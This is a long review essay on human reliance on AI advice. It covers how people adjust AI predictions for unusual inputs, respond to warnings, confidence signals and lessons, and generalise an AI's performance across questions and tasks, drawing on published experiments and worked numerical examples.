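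Following experts through a shift in their data is a different test from comparing experts who receive good and bad predictions. Clinicians would first need to work with an AI long enough, and with enough outcome feedback, to form a settled opinion of it. Researchers would then switch some of them to patients from a new hospital while the rest carried on as before. The study would also need first answers and an untrained comparison group, as any test of transfer does. Liu and colleagues' design has only one of these features, the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases.

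He and colleagues did measure the effect of a misleading track record, though in their experiment the AI's score was misleading, not the type of input. They asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice and highlighted words to explain it. Some participants also did a "debugging" exercise of eight reviews, in which they corrected the highlights, judged whether the advice was right, and then learned whether it was. The researchers hoped the exercise would help people tell good advice from bad, but participants who saw the AI's weaknesses early in it underestimated the AI's accuracy afterwards and relied on it less.

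He and colleagues suspect that this early exposure to errors put people off. The study's design offers a simpler explanation. To show the AI's strengths and weaknesses equally, the researchers had picked four reviews on which its advice was right and four on which it was wrong. Anyone who took those eight reviews as a fair sample would conclude that the AI was no better than chance, and would reasonably consult it less. The later reviews were of the same kind and about the same sort of hotels, so only the proportion of errors in the first eight had been unusual. That was enough to give people the wrong idea of the AI, even though they had just spent eight exercises studying how it went wrong.

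## Warnings, lessons and confidence signals for unusual inputs

Suppose an ice-cream shop manager orders stock using an AI that forecasts sales from the weather. The AI was trained on days between 10 and 30 degrees. On days like those, its forecast is now 2 crates too low because a school has opened next door. On a 38-degree day, far outside its training data, the forecast is 10 crates too low. The manager should add 2 crates on ordinary days and 10 on very hot ones. Adding 6 every day would leave the shop with 4 crates too many on ordinary days and 4 too few on very hot ones.

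*Warnings and Endorsements*, a 2025 paper by Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Kris Johnson Ferreira, Maya Balakrishnan and Jordan Tong, uses the term naïve adjusting for making corrections that are too similar on typical and outlying inputs. In the first of three experiments, some online participants faced a mixture of typical and outlying inputs, while others faced only one kind. The final predictions of people who faced the mixture were 143% to 176% further from optimal. With an increase of that size, a manager who is off by 2 crates when all the days are alike would be off by about 5.

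People who saw only outlying inputs came much closer to the optimal prediction, so the difficulty was probably in changing the correction from one input to the next, not in the outlying inputs themselves. A fixed correction can't replace that adjustment. If half the days are hot, a manager who always adds *c* crates, with *c* anywhere between 2 and 10, is off by *c* − 2 on ordinary days and 10 − *c* on hot ones, for an average error of 4 crates. If only one day in ten is hot, the best fixed correction is 2 crates, which gives an average error of 0.8. A manager could use that correction for years with few problems and then run 8 crates short on every day of a heatwave.

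A general lesson to be more careful with the AI might lead this manager to add more crates, but the lesson would help only if the manager added them on the right days.

### Labels on typical and outlying inputs

In the second experiment, the researchers tested showing participants a warning when an input's features made it an outlier and an endorsement when its features made it typical. Warnings alone reduced the deviation from the optimal prediction by 35% on average, endorsements alone by 28%, and both together by 49%.

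These effects are large, but they don't remove the whole problem. If the mixture had raised deviation as much in the second experiment as in the first, people with both labels would still have been about 24% to 41% further from the optimum than people who faced only one kind of input.

Warnings alone reduced the deviation to 65% of its original size, and adding endorsements reduced it to 51%. The further reduction is odd, because if every outlying input carries a warning, an input without one must be typical, and an endorsement adds no information. Some participants may not have worked out what a missing warning meant, or the second label may have kept the distinction in their minds. In either case, people seem to make better use of an explicit label than of one they have to infer.

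Some inputs are only a little unusual. A 31-degree day is outside the ice-cream AI's training range, but the forecast is probably only slightly worse than at 30 degrees. A manager who saw a warning and added 10 crates would do worse than one who ignored it. Any detector with a cut-off will give some warnings like this. The third experiment therefore included "fringeliers", the paper's word for inputs with features just outside the training range. Warnings and endorsements still helped.

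### Notes on an AI's known weak spots

A developer who has tested an AI on different kinds of input can tell users how accurate it is on each kind, rather than only warning them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) showed people this information in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers to sort hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images by what they showed, or birds by species.

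Each person judged 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of one group of five unusual items and 20% of another group of five. In the review task, the two unusual groups were reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. One third of participants worked without the AI, one third saw its answers, and one third saw its answers plus a note on each of the ten unusual items giving the AI's accuracy on that type of item.

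People who had the notes judged reviews and birds significantly more accurately than people without the AI. The AI's answers alone did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task. People without the AI already classified about 90% of satellite images correctly, and neither the AI nor the notes made a significant difference.

The notes worked as the researchers had hoped on one pair of woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on those birds than people with no AI, but people who also saw the notes did no worse. Participants could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart, but wrong advice misled them unless they had a reason to doubt it.

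The notes produced no significant improvement on the weak groups of reviews. A review is either real or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten from the weak groups would have got 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. The AI alone got 73%, and participants with notes scored lower than that. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Most people can't tell whether a review is fake by reading it, so they had no answer of their own that they trusted more.

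People also needed practice to benefit from the notes. Those with notes started the review task about as accurate as people who saw only the AI's answers, but they improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review, or 18 points over the whole task.

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the notes had a second benefit, because people relied more on the AI where no note appeared. If so, people take the absence of a note as a sign that the AI is right, which helps only if the AI is reliable on those items. The evidence for this benefit is thin. On ordinary items, both groups with the AI did better than people without it, but the researchers do not report a significant difference between people who had notes and people who had only the AI's answers.

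The notes covered both of the AI's weak groups, so the experiment tested people only on new examples of weaknesses they had been warned about, not on a weakness the developer had missed.

### Squirrels for a model trained on cats and dogs

An AI's stated confidence can also warn users that an input is unfamiliar. Ordinary image classifiers are bad at this because they assign every input to a category they were trained on. A model trained on cats and dogs may label a squirrel "cat" with high confidence. Newer models are designed to give low confidence to inputs outside their training categories. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), tested how people respond to that signal.

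In one experiment, 130 online workers supervised a model that labelled images as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 images and correct any wrong labels. Each image had a green border if the model's confidence was high and a yellow border if it was low. The model made five errors per round, all on images with yellow borders. For half the participants, the errors were on cats and dogs. For the rest, they were on squirrels and other small mammals, which participants had to relabel as "other".

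People corrected slightly fewer errors on the other animals (4.25 out of five, against 4.57 for cats and dogs), even though these might seem easier, since anyone can see that a squirrel is neither a cat nor a dog. They made each correction about half a second faster. They also rated their understanding of the model higher, but were no more willing to rely on it. Harris and colleagues suggest that people became complacent when the borders picked out the strange animals so reliably, but accept that such a small difference in corrections could be due to chance.

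Some participants had the opposite problem. Several wrote that they checked every image even after noticing that only the yellow ones were wrong. This checking seems to have introduced errors. Each person began with a $5 bonus and lost 25 cents for every image that ended up with the wrong label. The average bonus was $3.30, which implies about seven wrong labels per person. The model's uncorrected errors account for only about three of these. The other four or so were probably correct labels that people had changed.

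All participants knew before they started that the model could not classify other animals, so the squirrels were new to the model but no surprise to the people supervising it. The experiment compares two kinds of error when the coloured borders give a warning that is always accurate. It can't show how much the borders helped, because every participant had them.

### Lessons before the work begins

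Teaching users about an AI's limits takes less work than labeling every input, and users can apply the lesson where no detector is running. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied lessons in machine-learning literacy in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. He and colleagues group these lessons with tutorials that give users extra information about an AI. Two later experiments used lessons about one particular AI, with discouraging results.

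Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned about the skin-lesion AI before they rated its predictions. One group saw no examples of its output. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

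This last group's ratings differed from those of people who had seen no examples. The two groups also differed on three of six measures of how closely their trust ratings matched the AI's performance, and on four of six measures of how closely their accuracy estimates matched it. The researchers count this as partial support for the idea that showing people an AI's limitations improves calibration. However, the group that learned about distortions did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same mix of examples without that lesson, so the lesson may have contributed little by itself.

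Participants also rated different sets of 15 images. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the lesson explained about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions in their own set were. But much of the effect could come from the way calibration is calculated. If everyone gave the AI a trust rating of 70 out of 100 regardless of what they saw, people whose set had an accuracy of 70% would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set had an accuracy of 90% would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed anything. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is a better guide to what people noticed.

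The test images came from the AI's ordinary test data, so participants did not have to apply what they had learned about distortions to distorted pictures. Each image did carry a reliability score from 0 to 100, based on how closely the AI's processing of it resembled its processing of training images. Some images had a decisive-looking melanoma score but a very low reliability score, and these would be good cases for testing whether people respond to a signal of unfamiliarity. But the researchers compared people's ratings with the AI's performance across its test data or a whole set of images, which can't show whether people trusted the AI less on those images.

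The debugging exercise by He and colleagues was a more active lesson, since people had to find and correct the faults in the AI's explanations. The exercise used eight reviews, which a control group judged without corrections or feedback. All participants also judged ten hotel reviews with the AI's help before the exercise and ten afterwards, and the AI was right on eight of each ten.

The exercise did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Among those who did it, the share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer fell from 34% to 28%, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The clearest change was in people who saw the AI's worst examples first. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its correction 43% of the time before the exercise and 29% afterwards. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their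 own answer 59% of the time before and 61% afterwards.

This is the most direct evidence here that a general caution can lower reliance on good advice, but it is not strong. The changes in the groups that did the exercise did not differ significantly from those in the control group, and the order of the examples made no significant difference either. A lesson that stresses an AI's faults is also badly suited to people who already underestimate it, as these people did. They thought the AI was right on about six reviews in ten before the exercise and about the same afterwards, but it was right on eight.

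The later reviews came from the same collection, so He and colleagues did not test whether the lesson helped with unfamiliar kinds of review. A habit of looking for faults might be more useful with unfamiliar kinds, because there are more faults to find.

Both lessons taught people that the AI could be wrong but gave them no rule for telling when. A lesson could include one. For example, if the ice-cream manager learned that the AI was trained only on days between 10 and 30 degrees, the manager could spot unusual days with a thermometer instead of a detector. This should work whenever the unusual feature is visible, like the age of Liu and colleagues' defendants, and simple enough for a short rule. It wouldn't help the pathologist, who can see nothing unusual in the slides.

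### What a detector can miss

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can learn from familiar ones alone. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) use one-class classifiers, which learn a boundary around the training inputs and flag whatever falls outside it. Their system sends the flagged cases to a person and lets the AI handle others by itself, instead of showing people a warning.

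They added the detector because their system otherwise assigns each case to the person or the AI by estimating from past data which would do better. Past data contain few unfamiliar cases, so the estimate is least reliable where the AI is most likely to fail. Any confidence score that an AI learns only from its training data has the same problem.

Sending unfamiliar cases to people makes sense only if people handle them better than the AI does. Gao and colleagues argue that human reasoning often adapts well to new situations, and cite a study in which people set better prices than an algorithm for quotes with unique characteristics. But sending Liu and colleagues' short biographies to people would have made the results worse, because the AI was still more accurate on them. A warning could also make results worse if it persuaded people to reject advice that was better than their own judgment.

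A detector would be more useful if it responded only to changes that threaten the AI's accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) proposes a test of this kind. It trains several classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree as much as possible on the new data. Training data that determine the right answers to the new inputs limit how much the classifiers can disagree, so wide disagreement is a sign that the original AI may be unreliable on those inputs. The test could alert a hospital that its recent patients differ from the training data in a way that makes the AI less accurate. But a test on a whole batch of patients does not necessarily identify which ones the AI will get wrong, so a doctor would still need some way to tell them apart.

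When a detector misses an unusual input, people may take the missing warning as a sign that the AI is reliable on that input. This is an inference, since neither Cabrera and colleagues nor Harris and colleagues tested unmarked inputs that the AI handles poorly. The closest evidence is earlier work that Harris and colleagues cite, in which people supervising a model performed worst when it was often wrong but showed high confidence. Wrongly labeling an input as one the AI handles well would probably do more harm than omitting a warning, because people seem to respond more strongly to an explicit label.

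People also learn from experience how far to rely on the detector, and this learning can go out of date, just as their learning about the AI can. Suppose a detector gives a warning for 80% of unusual inputs and, by mistake, for 10% of familiar ones (these numbers are invented). The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases when the mix of inputs changes but the detector stays the same.

| | 5% of inputs unusual | 50% of inputs unusual |
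|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a warning | 135 | 450 |
| Share of these that are unusual | 30% | 89% |
| Inputs without a warning | 865 | 550 |
| Share of these that are unusual | 1% | 18% |

When unusual inputs are rare, most warnings are false alarms, and inputs without a warning are almost always ordinary. A sensible user learns to pay little attention to warnings and to relax when there are none. Cabrera and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue, in which people who see constant alerts begin to ignore them. Once half the inputs are unusual, nearly nine in ten warnings are correct, and almost one in five inputs without a warning is unusual. The user's old habits now lead them to ignore warnings that are usually right and to trust unmarked inputs that are much more likely to be unusual than before.

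## How people predict an AI's performance on questions they have not seen it answer

Most AIs come without a warning or a note on each input, so people have to guess how an AI will do on a new question from the answers they have seen. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot to work out the sales tax on an invoice, and the answer is right. The manager now expects it to get a currency conversion right too, is a little more hopeful about next year's budget, and has learned nothing about whether it can translate a letter into Polish. The manager has judged which other questions call for the same ability and raised expectations for those. After a failure, the same reasoning would lower them.

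This works well for human colleagues because people's abilities go together in familiar ways. A bookkeeper who can draw up a budget had to learn to add first, and one who gets simple sums wrong is unlikely to manage the budget. The manager has also had a lifetime to learn which skills go together in people. An AI's abilities depend on what its training covered, so a chatbot may draft a good budget and then misread a figure on a photographed receipt. The manager's reasoning would be sound if the questions that are similar or hard for people were also similar or hard for the chatbot.

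### Nineteen thousand predictions

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the human generalization function. A person has a prior belief, b(x), about the AI's chance of correctly answering a question x that they have not seen it answer. After they see its answer to another question, x′, the function updates that belief to b(x | x′).

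The researchers used an online survey to measure how people make these predictions. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, without learning which model it was. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections. One covers school and professional subjects, and the other contains problems that its compilers chose because language models did poorly on them.

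In a pilot with random pairs, most answers did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from the ones it ranked highest. This gave them 18,480 examples. They added 492 pairs to test the predictions, each with at least eight responses.

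People's sense of which questions are related was fairly predictable. Given one test pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. The figure was 60% for a formula that used only whether the model's answer was right, and 69% for one that also used whether both questions came from the same task. GPT-4, a far larger model, reached only 64% when given ten examples.

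Wrong answers had more influence on people's expectations than right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a person would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

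### How a better model can do worse

A model that gets more questions right always scores higher on a fixed set of questions, but it may not when people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind.

Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. Users of the weaker model work out its limits, give it only the arithmetic, and get 100 right answers. Users of the stronger model conclude that it is good at all mathematics, give it all 300 questions, and get 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it receives is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and the weaker model is more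 useful if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models that each get some questions right and some wrong, if one gets right everything the other does. Whether it happens in practice depends on which questions people choose to give the models. The researchers compared eight language models on 500 random pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. If b is the predicted belief that a model will get a question right, the model scored b when it was right and α(1 − b) when it was wrong, as a share of its highest possible score. A larger α gives mistakes more weight, and α/(1 + α) is how sure a person must be before using the AI. For people who need to be 50% sure, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. At 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and a much smaller model called Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.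 They conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. At the 99% level, α is 99, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong and is close to the average doubt people would have had about them. That average was a little under 40% for both models. The difference of 1.3 percentage points between them could plausibly be due to chance if GPT-4 got about a quarter of the 500 questions wrong.

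Scoring each model against its own maximum also removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and the strong one gets 20 wrong (these error rates are invented), and people would use each model on about 61% or 62% of the questions it gets wrong. They would accept about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one.

The comparison suggests that people would be no better at foreseeing the failures of a stronger model. BERT's predictions depended only on the two questions and on whether the answer shown was right. A stronger model gives more right answers, and each of them raises people's confidence in its answers to related questions, including the ones it will get wrong. In one case, people saw the model Llama-2 correctly track footballers' positions through a series of swaps and expected it to solve a second puzzle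 with almost the same wording, but it failed.

### Easy failures and hard successes

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people also assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for an AI. They call this human projection. The assumption matters because difficulty affects how much a person can learn from a result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong candidate for the bookkeeping job gets 96% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak candidate gets 80% and 20%. A strong AI gets 90% right and a weak AI gets 60%, regardless of how hard people find the questions. Before seeing any answers, the manager thinks a candidate or an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak.

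| Result the manager sees | Chance that the candidate is strong | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a hard question | 75% | 60% |
| Right on an easy question | 55% | 60% |
| Wrong on a hard question | 33% | 20% |
| Wrong on an easy question | 17% | 20% |

The manager learns most about the human candidate when the candidate gets a hard question right or an easy one wrong. A question's difficulty should not change what the manager learns from this AI's answer. A manager who judged the AI like a candidate would be too impressed when it got a hard question right and too forgiving when it got one wrong.

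To test whether people make this mistake, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while people solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard a problem was for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

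In one group, 911 people tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Their average estimate of 80% almost matched ChatGPT's actual success rate, but they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones.

Another 222 people made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. As the questions got harder, these estimates fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. But among the tenth of this group who gave the highest estimates overall, the fall was about as gentle as for ChatGPT. People may therefore have thought of ChatGPT much as they would of a person who is very good at maths, rather than only partly expecting it to find hard what people find hard.

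Participants then estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, saw the result on a different problem, and revised their estimate. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's figures, a success on a typical hard problem raised estimates for ChatGPT about 13 percentage points more than a success on a typical easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that some of the 13-point difference may arise because hard problems resemble each other more than they resemble easy ones.

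### Sixty chances to learn

People who have seen a single result still have to assume a lot, and experience might correct their assumptions. In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants saw 60 problems. For each one, they chose a person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy half and 23% of the hard half, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

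Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw it presented as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything and 55% chose the best plan, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, people who fully equate what is difficult for humans with what is difficult for an AI can never settle on the best plan. If the AI beats people on hard problems, they infer that it has more ability and must also beat people on easy ones. More than half of the Morgan group did settle on the best plan, so most of them either learned from the 60 results or never fully equated the two kinds of difficulty.

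The effect of the description is less certain. These results come from 117 people who saw the easy problems labeled as grade-school level and the hard ones as high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who didn't see those labels, the black-box description also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best plan. The researchers think many of those participants misjudged which problems people found hard. The black-box description also lowered people's general expectations of the AI, but the difference in the share who gave it everything remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

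### Useless answers about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar pattern outside mathematics. They worked with a parenting website whose chatbot, Dewey, picks its replies from a stock of answers that people have checked. Sometimes it picks an answer to a different question. If a parent asks for the best brand of car seat, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

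The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey, three helpful and then two useless. In the useless conversations, one group saw understandable misunderstandings and the other saw strange ones, though other parents had rated both sets of answers as equally unhelpful. People's estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange errors than after the understandable ones. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after understandable errors and 39% after strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, which is only about 15 people and 6 people.

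Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so they could not both be right about its accuracy. The second group's reasoning was still sensible, because someone who doesn't know how Dewey chooses its answers has a fair reason to worry when it confuses car seats with baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux can call the worry excessive because they know that Dewey measures the similarity of texts differently than people do, and that users found most of its answers very useful.

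### One general ability or several

People also have to decide how far what they learn about an AI in one subject applies to others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 203 online workers, who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. The sets covered art history, video games, cities and maths, with the subjects mixed together in each round. After each set, participants guessed their own score and the score of a partner, who was either a person or an AI. Two thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI partners to the human ones on accuracy in each subject.

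Kelly and colleagues analysed participants' guesses about their partners with item response theory, which school examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a test. A pupil's expected score depends on a − d, where a is ability and d is difficulty. Kelly and colleagues fitted this formula to the guesses instead of to answers, as examiners do, so a became the ability that participants believed their partner had.

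A version with a separate ability for each subject predicted the guesses better than a version with a single ability, for both AI and human partners, so people did notice strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's four abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the real correlations were about the same. When an AI partner did poorly overall, participants lowered their expectations in all four subjects after the first round, even though their first guesses for maths and video games had already been too low. After four rounds, their guesses for each subject were still too close to the AI's overall average.

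That is a mistake about these AI partners, but it might be a smaller one about a real AI. Kelly and colleagues chose a model separately for each subject, from several variants of two systems, to match the human scores. The AI partner may therefore have been several models under one name, in which case there was no particular reason for strength in one subject to predict strength in another, as it might with a single model.

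The results also seem to conflict with those of Vafa and colleagues, who found that seeing an AI answer one question usually doesn't change people's predictions about unrelated questions. The amount of evidence probably explains much of the difference. One answer about a sitcom may shift a person's confidence in an AI's arithmetic by less than a percentage point, which the person would report as no change. A score of 4 out of 12 is much more likely to cause a shift large enough to report.

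### Bids after easy and hard errors

If people take failures on easy tasks as a bad sign, they should be less willing to pay for an AI that fails on easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults, who watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

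Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they would write themselves. A correct diagram earned them $0.50. The researchers drew a price at random, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so someone who is indifferent to risk and expects to succeed half the time should bid $0.25.

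The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

One possible explanation is that bids are less sensitive than stated beliefs. For someone who doesn't mind risk, the three bids would imply chances of success of 54%, 48% and 42%, but the tool had just succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. A 40-point drop in the success rate people saw therefore lowered the chance implied by their bids by only 12 points, perhaps because they doubted their own instructions as well as the tool. If bids understate every change in belief to that extent, the 5-point difference that Dreyfuss and Raux found between easy and hard failures would change a bid by less than a cent, and Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect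 a difference of about 5 cents.

Anthis and colleagues point to a survey as a sign that beliefs had changed even though bids had not. People's ratings of how useful AI is to them changed less favourably after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). But the test was one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would not have been significant. The survey also covered AI in general, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity", so it did not measure what people believed about the diagram tool. In addition, the parents who saw Dewey's strange errors changed both their stated beliefs and their choice of link. The difference between beliefs and bids is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

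The design of the task probably matters more. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one result, on either an easy problem or a hard one. Anthis and colleagues' participants all saw the same ten diagrams, and only the position of the errors differed. Suppose the office manager sees a candidate answer one easy question and one hard one. A strong candidate has a 4% × 60% = 2.4% chance of failing the easy question and passing the hard one, and a weak candidate has a 20% × 20% = 4% chance. If the manager sees this pattern, she should put the chance that the candidate is strong at 2.4/(2.4 + 4) = 37.5%. The more natural pattern, passing the easy question and failing the hard one, has a 96% × 40% = 38.4% chance for a strong candidate and an 80% × 80% = 64% chance for a weak one, so the chance that the candidate is strong is again 37.5%.

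I chose those numbers to follow the simplest form of item response theory, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty.

In that form of the theory, when two candidates have answered the same questions, only the number of right answers matters, not which ones they missed. People who fully projected human difficulty onto the diagram tool could therefore have bid the same after easy errors as after hard ones. More elaborate versions of the theory would predict some difference, and people don't do these calculations in their heads, but the two experiments conflict much less than they seem to.

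Average bids can also hide what people learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Separate averages for simple and complex diagrams would show whether people had learned which kind the tool failed on.

Anthis and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that people may not mind an AI with unusual weaknesses as long as they can easily see where those are, as they can with a calculator. Both patterns of error in the experiment were easy to spot. The researchers propose testing this explanation with errors that depend on something less obvious, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels.

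People's familiarity with AI may matter too. Among participants who saw five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after easy errors than after hard ones, while the others did not. People who follow AI may have learned to expect strange failures. But the analysis was exploratory, and its margin of error is about as small as the one for all 577 participants, even though it covers fewer people. The researchers probably treated each person's several bids as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

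### How uneven current models are

In 2023, how hard people found a mathematics problem did not predict whether ChatGPT could solve it, but models have changed since. On SimpleBench, a set of written everyday reasoning questions and trick questions, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable scored 81.9%, and the claim on the benchmark's website that people outperform every model is now crossed out. People who expect an AI to correctly answer written questions like these when humans find them easy will now usually be right.

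Current models are consistently weak on some visual questions that people find easy, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) collects 2,876 of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, built from ones that at least one model had failed. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a question counted only if they got it right on every repeated try and close variant, so a model that answers one question correctly may still fail a nearly identical one.

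Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies from question to question in ways that users can't infer. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gives an example using trivia questions in French. Models averaged 60% on beginner questions, 52% on intermediate ones and 48% on expert ones, so difficulty for humans helped predict their performance overall. But on the six topics where models did worst, they scored close to chance at every level, while five French speakers did gradually worse as the questions got harder. On a topic where a model does little better than guessing, it is about as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one, and users who don't know which topics these are will trust it too much on the easy questions.

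People may also form expectations before they see any answers. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had 162 people work on three tasks with GPT or Claude models of differing ability, and varied the model name and capability scores they saw independently of the model they used. Participants' evaluations reflected what they had been led to expect more than how well the model performed. The experiment measured impressions of a model as a whole, not predictions about particular questions. Repeating Dreyfuss and Raux's estimates with a current model would show whether people still expect too much of an AI on easy problems and too little on hard ones, now that AIs fail fewer of both.

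## Carry-over of expectations when the same AI is given a new task

Suppose the office manager has checked invoices with a chatbot for a month and now asks it to plan a business trip. She has never seen it plan one, so she will probably base her first guess about its accuracy partly on how accurate she thinks it is with invoices. If a 10-point increase in her estimate of its accuracy on invoices raises her estimate for trip planning by 3 points, the carry-over is 30%.

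*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured carry-over in 240 American adults. Participants worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips, and answering everyday-knowledge questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. Equal numbers of participants did the tasks in each of the six possible orders.

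For each question, participants either answered it themselves or handed it to the assistant. They then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next question right. They also made this estimate before the first question of each task, so the researchers could compare the last estimate on one task with the first estimate on the next.

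A final estimate 10 points higher on one task predicted a starting estimate 3.0 points higher on the next. The figure was 4.3 points in a simpler analysis that did not account for some people being more optimistic than others on every task.

Participants also learned slowly within each task. At the start of a task, they said what they would expect of the assistant if its next answer was right and if it was wrong. The researchers used these replies to calculate how far Bayes' rule would move each person's belief after each result. Actual beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far (52% in the main analysis, 47% to 49% in others). Slow learning makes a mistaken first guess last longer, so carry-over affects more of the new task.

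The true rate may be higher than half, because random error in the hypothetical replies makes people look slower to learn than they are. Only about half of the updates came with replies that passed the strictest consistency checks, which suggests that many people found those questions confusing.

### The part played by actual accuracy

People's starting estimates on a new task were also higher when the assistant had been more accurate on the previous one, by 0.088 points for each point of accuracy. People who had done the picture questions first therefore started about 5 points higher than people who had done the grammar questions first. But when Biswas and colleagues included people's final estimates in the same model, accuracy had no significant effect of its own.

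These two results are consistent. An AI's accuracy on invoices can change what the manager expects of it on trips only by changing what she believes about the AI. Once a statistical model includes that belief, adding accuracy explains little more. The AI's real performance still matters because it can change that belief.

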